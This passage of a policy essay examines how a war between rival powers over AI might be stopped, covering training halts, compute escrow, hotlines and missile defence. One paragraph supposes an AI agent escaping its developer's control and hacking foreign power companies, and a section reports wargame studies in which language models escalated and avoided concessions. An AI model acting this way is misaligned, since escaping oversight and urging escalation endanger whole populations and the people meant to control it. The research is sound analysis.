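A smaller dispute in Korea is closer to the problem with AI. The UN Command wanted inspections throughout the country and a ban on repairing airfields, because it feared losing air superiority. The Chinese and North Koreans rejected the ban, and the UN Command dropped it in April 1952. The two sides agreed on a supervisory commission of four neutral countries, but over the years ignored or abandoned many of the armistice's terms. Boose credits the long truce mainly to memories of the war and to the strong forces on both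 sides. Korea could stay at peace while both sides rearmed because neither expected to end up at the other's mercy as a result, whereas rivals in AI might well expect to.

### Four tests and five candidates

A good stopping point for a war over AI would pass four tests:

1. **Both sides can see it.** Schelling's work suggests that it should differ in kind from the alternatives, so that neither side mistakes a stop for a pause.
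2. **Both prefer it to fighting on.** It has to lie within the bargaining range, which may have moved since the war began.
3. **Each can check that the other is complying.** Otherwise suspicion alone could restart the war.
4. **Rebuilding will not undo it.** If one side expects to be helpless once its enemy recovers, it has Reiter's reason to keep fighting.

The table applies the tests to five places where the fighting might stop.

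| Candidate | Can both see it? | Would both prefer it? | Can they check it? | Does it survive rebuilding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes only on frontier AI sites | Partly, as many sites also serve civilians | Perhaps, if losses are similar | Missiles yes, cyberattacks less so | No |
| Halt to large training runs | Yes, if the limit is simple | The side behind probably would | With difficulty | Yes, while it lasts |
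| Ceasefire in place | Yes | The side that recovers faster would | Mostly | No |
| Shared or third-party control of compute | Only if someone has already proposed it | Perhaps, at a high price to the leader | Yes, at the shared sites | Better than the others |
| Return to the position before the war | Yes for territory, hardly for AI | The side that was ahead would | Yes for territory | No |

Confining strikes to frontier AI sites would limit a war and might make it easier to end. Schelling points out that the place of the first attack suggests a limit, and that retaliating somewhere else makes the limit harder to recognise. A state that lost a data centre could therefore send a clearer message by hitting a data centre than by hitting a naval base. This would work badly if the attacker had few large sites of its own, or if a strike also cut power to a city. The victim might then mistake a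 limited attack for a general one.

A ceasefire in place is the easiest to arrange, because both sides only have to stop shooting at an agreed hour. It freezes the front in a land war, but in a war over AI the main contest would continue in the surviving data centres. The side with more chips left would gain from every month of the ceasefire. The two sides would probably disagree about whether to stop fighting before settling terms, as Russia and Ukraine did in 2025. Strachan notes that Ukraine wanted a ceasefire before negotiations, while Russia wanted to go straight to a settlement on its own terms. In a war over AI, the side that expected to rebuild faster would want the ceasefire first, while its enemy would want limits on training first.

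Returning to the prewar position has a strong natural appeal and might well end a war over Taiwan. It is a poor way to end a preventive war, because one side started fighting to escape that position. It also couldn't be restored exactly, since destroyed chips would take years to replace and whoever stole models would still have copies.

A halt to training and shared control of compute address the cause of the war more directly, but they would be harder to negotiate while fighting continues. The two sides could first limit their strikes to AI sites, then agree on a short ceasefire and a halt to large training runs, and use that time to negotiate control of the compute. The experience of the Korean War suggests that the first step should be simple and should stay in force if talks on the rest run late.

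### Bombing nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran

States have tried to end a dangerous programme by destroying its facilities. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. France had promised to shut the reactor down if it found signs of weapons work, according to an article from the University of Southern California's Dornsife College. The article also cites a study that called Iraq's pursuit of a bomb before the attack "directionless and disorganized".

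Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack on the Osirak reactor prompted Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the raid delayed Iraq much, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to make plutonium. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed did far more to end the programme.

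Iran is a more recent case. Israel attacked it on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran answered by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire began on 24 June. Between Iran and the United States, this was a good example of a visible limit. The Americans had struck only nuclear sites, Iran had made a show of retaliating, and both could stop there. (Israel's campaign was much broader.)

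But the ceasefire left the nuclear dispute open. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. After the attack, it suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for the stockpile. The United States and Israel attacked again in late February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire. They had other quarrels with Iran, so the nuclear dispute cannot fully explain the second war, but that war does show that bombing the facilities had not removed the fear behind the first.

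In both countries the strikes postponed the dispute, but this doesn't always happen. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and Syria never rebuilt it, though a civil war began there four years later. Postponement can also be useful if governments use the time to negotiate or the threatened state finds other ways to protect itself.

Bombing a rival's AI program would probably delay it for less time than bombing a nuclear weapons program. In the earlier example, a country that lost 90% of its chips replaced them in about nine months. Bombing would also leave the rival with copies of its models and the knowledge of how to train them. Suppose, with invented figures, that retaliation for each strike does 2 units of damage to the attacker, and that a full-scale war would do 50. Over 24 years, the attacker would suffer 6 units of damage if each strike gained eight years, but 64 if each gained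 nine months, which is more than in a full-scale war. An attacker whose strikes gained only nine months would have to live with its rival's AI, negotiate, or widen the war to chip factories and power supplies.

### Checking a halt to training

A mutual halt would avoid this cycle of strikes only if each side could confirm that the other had stopped. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors would have to locate the AI chips, rule out sites that could not contribute to a large run, and then check what the remaining chips were doing.

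One recommendation is to locate chips by following the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings, because few factories make advanced chips. Inspectors would compare sales and factory records with the chips they counted in each data centre, then install cameras to make sure no chips leave. They could begin at once if governments let them in. New chips could also report their own location, but engineers would first have to make them much harder to tamper with.

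Checking what the chips are doing is harder, because the same chips can train a model or answer users. A data centre could keep a log of its work, and inspectors could rerun part of that work to see whether the results matched. They would need a computing site that both governments trusted with their secrets, which would be very hard to set up during a war. Measuring power use would be less intrusive, but a determined state could probably disguise training.

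Scher and Thiergart see more promise in restricting the links between chips. Engineers could divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and links between groups just fast enough to carry text. The groups could still answer users' questions, but they couldn't efficiently exchange the large updates that training requires. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and watch for changes, but they wouldn't need to read any code. Hospitals and banks could keep using AI during the halt, which makes this a much better wartime measure than switching everything off.

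The faster hidden chips could finish a forbidden run, the more thorough inspectors have to be. If a run takes *W* chip-days of work, *n* hidden chips need *W*/*n* days. Suppose a frontier run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. A secret site with 5,000 chips would need 2,000 days, more than five years, but ten such sites working together could finish in 200 days. Those 50,000 chips would be 1% of a national stock of 5 million. In this example, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips within 200 days.

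A secret run also becomes easier over time. If better methods cut the computing needed by two-thirds a year, after two years the 5,000 chips would need only 222 days. A long halt would therefore require stricter limits each year, or restrictions on research as well.

Nobody has carried out inspections like these, so any timetable is a guess. The figures below draw partly on past arms-control inspections. In 1988 American inspectors visited more than 100 missile sites in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in two months, working from lists that Moscow had supplied. UN inspectors in Iraq, who faced obstruction, worked for more than seven years and still could not certify that no banned weapons remained.

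| What inspectors check | Main method | Rough time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Known training sites have shut down | Satellite images of cooling equipment, observers on site | Days |
| Declared chips are where they should be | Visits, counts and sales records | Two or three months |
| Working chips are not training a large model | Slower links between groups of chips, logs | Several months |
| No large stock of chips is hidden | Factory records, interviews, intelligence | A year or more |

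The two sides could start by shutting down a few dozen named training sites, then use inspectors to extend the halt to others. Satellites could confirm the first shutdowns within days. During the first months, each side would have to accept some risk that the other was cheating. They are more likely to accept that risk if both are far from a decisive advance than if one is weeks away.

During a war, a state might also fear that inspectors were choosing targets for the next round of strikes, a sharper form of the problem Coe and Vaynman found in peacetime arms control. Inspectors from neutral countries would help a little. Scher and Thiergart also warn that most technical methods need years of development, but they think one promising kind of hardware, a secure processor that sits beside each chip and monitors it, could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years. A government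 that wanted this option in a war would have to fund its development now.

### Reassuring the side that is behind

Verification would not help if the halt left one side permanently weaker and afraid of what would follow. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about preventing a war, but an enemy deciding whether to stop fighting would want the same assurance.

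Patell and Guest give two reasons for a rival to doubt such a promise. A penalty that looks large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. A government's intentions can also change, since officials leave and power may alter those who stay. War would make the second doubt worse, because a country that had just been attacked might want revenge.

Many familiar signals of good faith would therefore fail. Cancelling an expensive weapon, for instance, would not distinguish a peaceful government from an aggressive one, because an aggressive government would be just as willing to cancel a weapon to avoid an attack while it finished its AI. Public promises would work a little better if breaking them damaged a leader's reputation, though voters might forgive a broken promise that had made their country dominant.

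The US Congress could make a first strike somewhat harder to launch by passing a law that gives it a say beforehand, but it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour, so similar wording might not cover it. Developers could also train models to respect other countries' sovereignty, but for now users can often get around such training, and a government that held the model could remove it.

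The most interesting proposal in *Demonstrating Restraint* is to put compute in escrow, which means handing it to a third party as security for a promise. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a country it did not control. It would use them remotely for its own work, so they could stay there indefinitely without sitting idle. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

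An escrow would have to be large enough to matter, and old chips lose value as better ones appear, so an agreement should specify a share of the country's total computing capacity rather than a number of chips. The United States might also try to take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack, which would oblige the United States to strike two countries at once. Hosting the chips would be a serious risk, and Iran's attacks on American data centres in the Gulf show that the other side might attack a third country too.

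Patell and Guest admit that nothing on their list would reassure a rival that was certain of American dominance and American hostility. But real governments are less certain than that, so assurances that fall well short of proof could still end a war. In a hypothetical example, a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can bring dominance at all, an 80% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 90% chance that it would then destroy the rival's independence. The combined chance is 36%. If the rival prefers to keep fighting whenever that chance exceeds 30%, it fights on. Assurances that lowered only the last figure, from 90% to 70%, would reduce the combined chance to 28%, and the rival would stop.

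### Sharing benefits and sharing power

The side ahead in AI could also offer its enemy a share in what AI produces, such as medicines, cheap computing or part of the revenue. This would make peace more attractive, but the side ahead could stop sharing these once it was strong enough. The side behind would be safer with a share of the power itself, such as chips in its own territory or copies of the best models.

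In the earlier example of a preventive war, state B attacked because it could expect 0.20 of the stake a year by fighting at once, but at most 0.15 once state A was certain to win. Suppose A gives B enough compute to limit A's future chance of victory to 90%. By fighting later, A could then get 0.75 (0.90 minus the 0.15 it would lose by going to war), so it can credibly promise to leave B 0.25. B has no reason to attack, because this is more than the 0.20 it expects from war. A gives up some of its advantage but avoids the 0.15 loss.

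In practice, A would be arming a country that had recently bombed it. Sharing the best models would also spread any dangerous abilities they had, including the ability to help with biological weapons. Chips are better to share because the two sides can count them and restrict how they are linked. The two sides could put much of their compute under joint control. Either could shut it down, but neither could start a large training run alone. This resembles escrow, but it protects both sides and doesn't depend on a neutral host.

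Allies may need reassurance too. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, tried to wreck the armistice in June 1953 by releasing prisoners. He agreed to abide by it only after the United States promised a defence treaty and large amounts of aid, and after Chinese attacks had nearly destroyed two of his divisions. In a war over AI, Taiwan could be in a similar position if Washington and Beijing made a deal about compute that left Taiwan's security unclear.

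### Proposing a stopping point before a war

Shared control of compute stands out much less than a river or an old border, so it could become a focal point only if people already knew about it. Schelling thought that one side could do much to establish a focal point by itself. He imagined two parachutists in a plane, one of whom idly remarks that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would go to the highest hill. If the plane then fails, both will probably go to that hill, even if the other parachutist thought the idea was stupid.

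A government could publish a short plan for stopping a war over AI, naming the training sites that would shut down first and the countries that might supply inspectors. Its rivals could remember the plan even if they denounced it. They would have less reason to denounce it if neutral countries or researchers proposed it instead.

Some governments may refuse even to discuss a plan for stopping a war. Schelling notes that a state may want its enemy to believe that any war would be uncontrollable, because this makes the enemy more cautious. A state that relies on threats of sabotage to restrain a rival's AI project could reason the same way. But once fighting began, that state would need a way to end the war as much as its enemy would.

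Little private money goes to such preparations. Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* estimates that at most one-thirtieth of philanthropic spending on nuclear issues supports work on what happens after the first nuclear weapon explodes, including how to limit and end the war. Planning for a war over AI could start cheaply, with exercises in which former American and Chinese officials try to agree on a halt while each side's advisers look for ways to cheat on it.

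## Keeping leaders able to talk and decide during a war

A plan for stopping a war is only useful if someone can carry it out. Suppose that two weeks into a war between the United States and China, both presidents want a ceasefire at noon the next day. Somebody with authority has to be alive to agree to it, a message has to reach the enemy, and the enemy has to believe it is genuine. Each side's order then has to reach its own forces, and they have to obey it. If each of these five steps independently had a 90% chance of working, the chance that all five would work would be only 59%.

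### Where a ceasefire order could fail

Before killing himself on 30 April 1945, Hitler named Admiral Karl Dönitz as the next head of state, so Germany still had a leader who could authorise its surrender. Dönitz did so, and his representatives signed it a week after Hitler's death. A modern attack could kill a leader and several likely successors at once. American law sets a public order of succession to the presidency, but China has no comparable order for replacing the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who commands its armed forces.

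Most government plans for surviving an attack are secret. Secrecy protects leaders' successors but can leave an enemy unsure whom to negotiate with. The plans can also give power to the wrong people. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that plans under President Eisenhower would have let a handful of his friends take over and nationalise industries. Commanders might not obey such a group.

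Forgery is a danger at two of the steps, because either the enemy or a side's own forces could receive a false message. In March 2022 hackers spread a fake video in which President Zelensky told Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. It was crude and he quickly denied it, but AI can now make much more convincing fakes. Soldiers who know this may reject a real order. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, thought leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War were a trick, and he held out until 1974, when his former commander came to relieve him in person. Secret codes are better proof that a message is real than a familiar face or voice, as long as the people who hold the codes survive.

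Some forces may refuse an order they know to be real. The night before Emperor Hirohito's surrender broadcast in August 1945, army officers occupied the palace grounds and searched for the recording of it. They didn't find it, and members of the imperial family then flew to commands overseas to make sure the forces there obeyed.

Automated weapons can also fight faster than orders reach them. Suppose an order takes 40 minutes to reach two drone forces that trade attacks every two minutes. They would fight 20 more rounds after their leaders had agreed to stop, and each side might conclude that the other was cheating. Leaders could allow for this delay by setting the ceasefire to start several hours later, but drones cut off by jamming would still not receive the order. Engineers could design the drones so that their permission to attack lapses after, say, six hours unless a commander renews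 it. The drones would then stop attacking without receiving a message. But an enemy could disarm them by jamming the renewals, so armed forces may resist the idea.

Faster fighting could also leave leaders less time to decide. Ruhl describes a two-week crisis compressed into two hours, with no time for someone like Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who helped prevent the launch of a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis, to intervene. Ruhl accepts that faster systems could instead give leaders more time to decide carefully.

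### The hotlines between Washington, Moscow and Beijing

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It has always carried text rather than voice. It began as a teletype link over a cable, which a Finnish farmer once cut with his plough. It moved to satellites in the 1970s and to a form of email in 2008. Its operators send each other test messages every hour.

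The link proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967, when the two governments exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the area. Moscow might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. In 2022 the American and Russian armed forces opened another line soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, but used it only once in the first nine months.

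Moscow and Beijing had a worse failure of communication in March 1969, while their troops were fighting on the border. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone the Chinese leadership, but the operator in Beijing called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. The danger eased only after he met the Chinese premier at Beijing airport that September. The two countries agreed on a new line between their presidents in 1998.

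The United States and China also set up a presidential hotline in 1998 and a defence hotline ten years later. China has often left American calls unanswered. After American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang waited a week before speaking to President Clinton. In 2001 Chinese leaders did not respond to repeated calls after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan Island. China also refused a call from the US defence secretary in 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Ruhl quotes a Biden administration official who complained that the hotlines had "rung kind of endlessly in empty rooms".

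Chinese officials may stay silent because they have no authority to say anything until the leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days. Another possible reason is that some in Beijing think good emergency communications make it safer for American forces to operate near China. Ruhl suggests that silence may be useful because it leaves an opponent guessing, and adds that China might well answer in what it considered a real crisis.

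China also withholds talks as a protest. It cut off several military dialogues in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The American and Chinese defence chiefs spoke again in April 2024, according to Robertson's *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (2024). That November, China's minister declined a meeting with his American counterpart, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

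Some of the difficulty comes from Washington. When the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, went to Beijing with President Trump in May 2026, he does not appear to have met separately with China's defence minister. The think tank CSIS, in *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, attributes this to a long-standing American reluctance to treat the minister as the right counterpart. That position has some basis, since the minister does not command China's forces, but it would help in an emergency if the two governments had already agreed who calls whom.

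Calls do get through when both sides want them to. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an attack, and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reached his Chinese counterpart and told him that none was coming. If China wanted to end a war, it would have a strong reason to answer the phone. The greater danger is that it won't answer at the start of a crisis, when it might still be deciding what it wants.

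The American and Chinese armed forces talked fairly often in late 2026. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, including possible new channels, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Naval officers met later that month to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In September the two sides had promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". By mid-November disagreements inside the American administration were delaying the memorandum, according to the Russian magazine Profil, which cited the South China Morning Post.

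### A channel for AI incidents

At the same September summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident with one of its own models. As of 17 November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

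Such a channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack. Suppose an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and began breaking into Chinese power companies. Beijing might take this for the start of a war. If Washington sent a warning before the damage was obvious, with technical details that helped Chinese engineers block the agent, that would be fairly good evidence of an accident. An apology afterwards would be much weaker evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack could also apologize.

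Washington and Beijing would need practice using the AI channel. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for regular contact. The two sides could begin by reporting minor incidents, so that their first message is not the most alarming one. During a war, the channel would be of little use unless its staff could quickly reach the people who command the armed forces.

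### Links that could survive an attack

The Washington–Moscow hotline may not work in the kind of war it would be needed to stop. Ruhl quotes a public assessment from the 1990s that found it was "not designed to survive or function in a war environment". Its main parts had essentially no protection against nuclear effects or jamming. Ruhl stresses that much of the information is classified, so the link may be better protected than it appears. Governments already spend heavily to protect links to their own nuclear forces, and he thinks they could use the same methods for a link to the enemy.

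CATALINK, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, aims to build leaders a communications system that keeps working during a conflict. Its published concept combines a simple device running open-source software with a mesh of radio relays on many frequencies. If an attack destroyed some relays, short text messages could travel through the others. Because the software is open-source, each government could check it for hidden flaws, which matters when neither side would trust the other's equipment. The project was still looking for support in February 2026, when it held a workshop in Geneva, according to the institute's *Reinvigorating Crisis Communications in an Era of Emerging Technologies* (2026).

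A leader in hiding might be afraid to use radio because a transmission can reveal its source. Connecting the shelter by buried cable to distant radio relays would reduce this risk. Neutral governments can also carry messages, as Switzerland and Sweden did for Japan's surrender offer in 1945. Sending messages this way is slower, but it costs little to prepare and does not depend on one network.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

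Leaders who can still communicate may rely on AI for advice. Bessent said in November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The human involved could still follow a model's advice, so it matters what models recommend.

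In an early test, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three newer models in longer crises, with the models playing 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and secretly chose a real one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

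| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 7% |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. However, the models rarely reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident after it had already chosen very aggressive actions.

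The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high because Payne counts every action at or above that level, including threats of a larger nuclear attack. A model could therefore be counted without firing a weapon. Each model's percentages are also based on only 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate more under deadlines, reaching tactical nuclear use in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not be the whole cause. If they are, an ultimatum meant to force a ceasefire could lead an AI adviser to recommend a risky escalation before time runs out.

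These games cannot show how often a human leader would use nuclear weapons. The models faced no real consequences, and every game ended with a winner, which gave them little reason to concede. Developers have since replaced all three models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts by giving both a US–China crisis. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and that the scenario's framing strongly affected them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

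The most useful finding for ending a war is that models leave out concessions. A leader who asks a model for the best next move may never hear about a compromise, even if the model could describe a good one when asked. It would be sensible to require that any AI adviser's options include at least one way to stop the fighting. Researchers could test whether this helps by giving teams of former officials the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, then comparing how often they offer a ceasefire.

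### Whether to spare the enemy's command

An enemy whose headquarters has been destroyed may be unable to surrender. The United States kept Emperor Hirohito in place in 1945, and his order helped get millions of Japanese soldiers to lay down their arms. American nuclear war plans in the early 1960s included an option to spare the Soviet central command at first, partly so that somebody could negotiate, but a presidential directive in 1980 put more weight on attacking the Soviet leadership.

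Attacks on command systems can also cause the escalation they are meant to prevent. James Acton (2018) of the Carnegie Endowment warned that some satellites and communications serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If the United States attacked such a system to slow a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, Beijing might fear a nuclear first strike. Local commanders cut off from the capital might also act on their own.

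The military case for attacking command systems is strong, though. They are usually lawful targets, and an army that cannot coordinate its forces is easier to defeat, which may shorten the war. In 1991 the American-led coalition bombed Iraqi headquarters and telephone exchanges from the first night, and Iraq could still send generals to agree ceasefire terms six weeks later. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons that a frightened leader might launch.

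A partial restraint seems more realistic than sparing every headquarters. Each side could avoid attacking the other's top leadership, nuclear command and hotline, while still attacking the headquarters that direct particular battles. But a national leader may use the same links to run the conventional war, and an enemy commander who is losing will want to cut them. Cyber operations add to the problem, because software planted in a command network to spy on it can look like preparation for an attack. Even leaders who kept their communications might fail to limit the war. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* acknowledges that nobody knows how feasible it is to control escalation.

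The hotline is the easiest part to protect by agreement, since sparing it gives up almost no military advantage and each side would notice at once if it stopped working. Governments would have to keep its equipment out of military headquarters and shared data centres, where an enemy attacking something else could cut the link by accident.

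## Which military defences calm a crisis and which worsen it

In a crisis between nuclear powers, each side has to judge whether it would lose much less by striking first than by being struck. Military defences affect that judgement, and some make striking first look better.

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking compared with the cost of defending. If an invader has to spend $3 to overcome every $1 that the defender spends, defence has the advantage. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why this balance matters even between states that want peace. Weapons that one state buys for its own safety can frighten its neighbour into arming too. If attacking is cheap, the neighbour may also decide to attack first.

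Jervis also asked whether a state can tell its rival's defences apart from preparations for an attack. Minefields and coastal forts are easy to recognise as defences because they can't move, whereas tanks can defend a border or cross it. States are safest when defending is easier than attacking and defences are recognisable. They are in most danger when attacking is easier and offensive and defensive weapons look the same, because even a peaceful state may then prepare to strike first. Although its interceptors can't destroy a city, a missile shield can also help an attacker by protecting it from retaliation.

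Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks, and found that growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. War on the Rocks gives the example of software flaws, which an attacker can use only if the defender has missed them. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds the same share of them. If each finds 10%, the attacker can expect to have 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 usable flaws. At 50% it can expect 25, and at 90% it can expect 9 again.

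A half-built defence may therefore be worse than none. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* similarly concludes that, in war generally, states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when the balance is in the middle. In that middle range, they need big forces to deter each other, and any wars that still happen are large.

### How a shield can reward striking first

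Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and David Thaler published an index of first-strike stability in 1989. Kent explains it in *Thinking About America’s Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008. The cost of a nuclear war to state A is

*C*<sub>A</sub> = *D*<sub>A</sub> + 0.3 × (1 − *D*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *D*<sub>A</sub> is the share of A's people, industry and other things it values that the war destroys, and *D*<sub>B</sub> is the same share for its enemy. The 0.3 reflects an assumption that states care more about limiting their own losses than about harming the enemy. To get the index, one divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of being struck first, then multiplies the two ratios. An index of 1 means neither side gains by striking first, and an index near 0 means at least one side gains a great deal.

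Suppose countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each. Whoever strikes first uses 500 to destroy 700 of the enemy's, then fires the other 500 at cities. The victim retaliates with its remaining 300. Suppose 100 warheads destroy 40% of what a country values, 300 destroy 80% and 500 destroy 90%. A then builds a shield over its cities that can stop 200 warheads.

| | No shield | A has a shield |
|---|---|---|
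| A's cost of striking first | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| A's cost of being struck first | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| B's cost of striking first | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| B's cost of being struck first | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Index | 0.75 | 0.40 |

A's shield does little if B strikes first, because 300 of the 500 warheads aimed at A's cities still land. If A strikes first, only 100 land. B also has more reason to hurry, because it now stands to lose more by waiting.

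If a state loses nothing in peace, it loses less by striking first only when it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is higher than its ratio. That threshold is 86% for both sides without the shield, and the shield lowers it to 50% for A and 80% for B. No sane leader would start a nuclear war on a quiet day at either threshold, but in a severe crisis a leader might well believe that the chance of attack was above 50%.

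Equal missile defences can still give one side a reason to strike first. In one example in Kent's RAND memoir, the United States and the Soviet Union can each stop 3,800 warheads, but the Soviet Union has more warheads that can destroy missile silos. If the United States strikes first, it achieves nothing, and 3,200 Soviet warheads get through its defences in reply. If the Soviet Union strikes first, the United States is left with exactly 3,800 warheads, all of which Soviet defences can stop, so the Soviet Union survives only if it attacks first.

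Kent found that stability was fairly high when neither side had missile defences, fell into what he called a "sinkhole" as defences grew, and rose again when both sides had very strong ones. He once showed the chart to a senior official in President Reagan's missile defence programme, who said they wanted to be at a point that was near the bottom of the sinkhole.

The index leaves out the motive for preventive war. A perfect shield on one side only would score as fairly stable, because the other side would lose badly whether it struck first or second. But a state that expected its rival to complete such a shield would have a strong motive to attack before it was finished. The index also assumes that leaders calculate, whereas *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) considers leaders who might strike out of desperation or fatalism.

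Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 showed the same mechanism without nuclear weapons. Israel struck first and destroyed many of Iran's missile launchers. Iran still fired about 550 ballistic missiles over 12 days, and Israel said it intercepted about 86% of those it tried to stop. Around 30 people died in Israel. Israel had other reasons to attack, but its leaders could expect the first strike and missile defences together to keep their losses fairly low.

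### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned national missile defence ordered by President Trump, is meant to stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system broadly like this would cost about $1.2 trillion to build and run for 20 years. The system it analysed had four layers of interceptors, one of them in orbit. That system could handle an attack by a regional power or a small one by Russia or China, but a full-scale attack could overwhelm it, according to Fox Business' *CBO estimates Trump's Golden Dome missile defense system could cost $1.2T*.

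The orbital layer accounts for most of the cost. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth in about 90 minutes and must hit a missile during the few minutes its engines burn, so nearly all of them are too far away to reach it at any given moment. The CBO assumed that stopping up to ten missiles launched at once could take about 7,800 interceptors, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Atmospheric drag would bring them down within about five years, so the United States would have to keep replacing them.

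This layer would cost $743 billion over 20 years, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. That is about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. A rival could build ten more for a small fraction of that, and if it launched all twenty together from one area, the United States might need about twice as many interceptors. Kent similarly found in the 1960s that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any American defence with a larger attack, and at less expense.

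The administration's estimates are far lower. President Trump said $175 billion, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised that to $185 billion, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). Guetlein told lawmakers that outsiders take the cost of an old system and multiply it, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). He has a point, because the CBO priced "one illustrative approach" rather than an actual plan (AP, 2026). But other designs could cost more. Wilkins's *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (2026) cites an American Enterprise Institute estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years.

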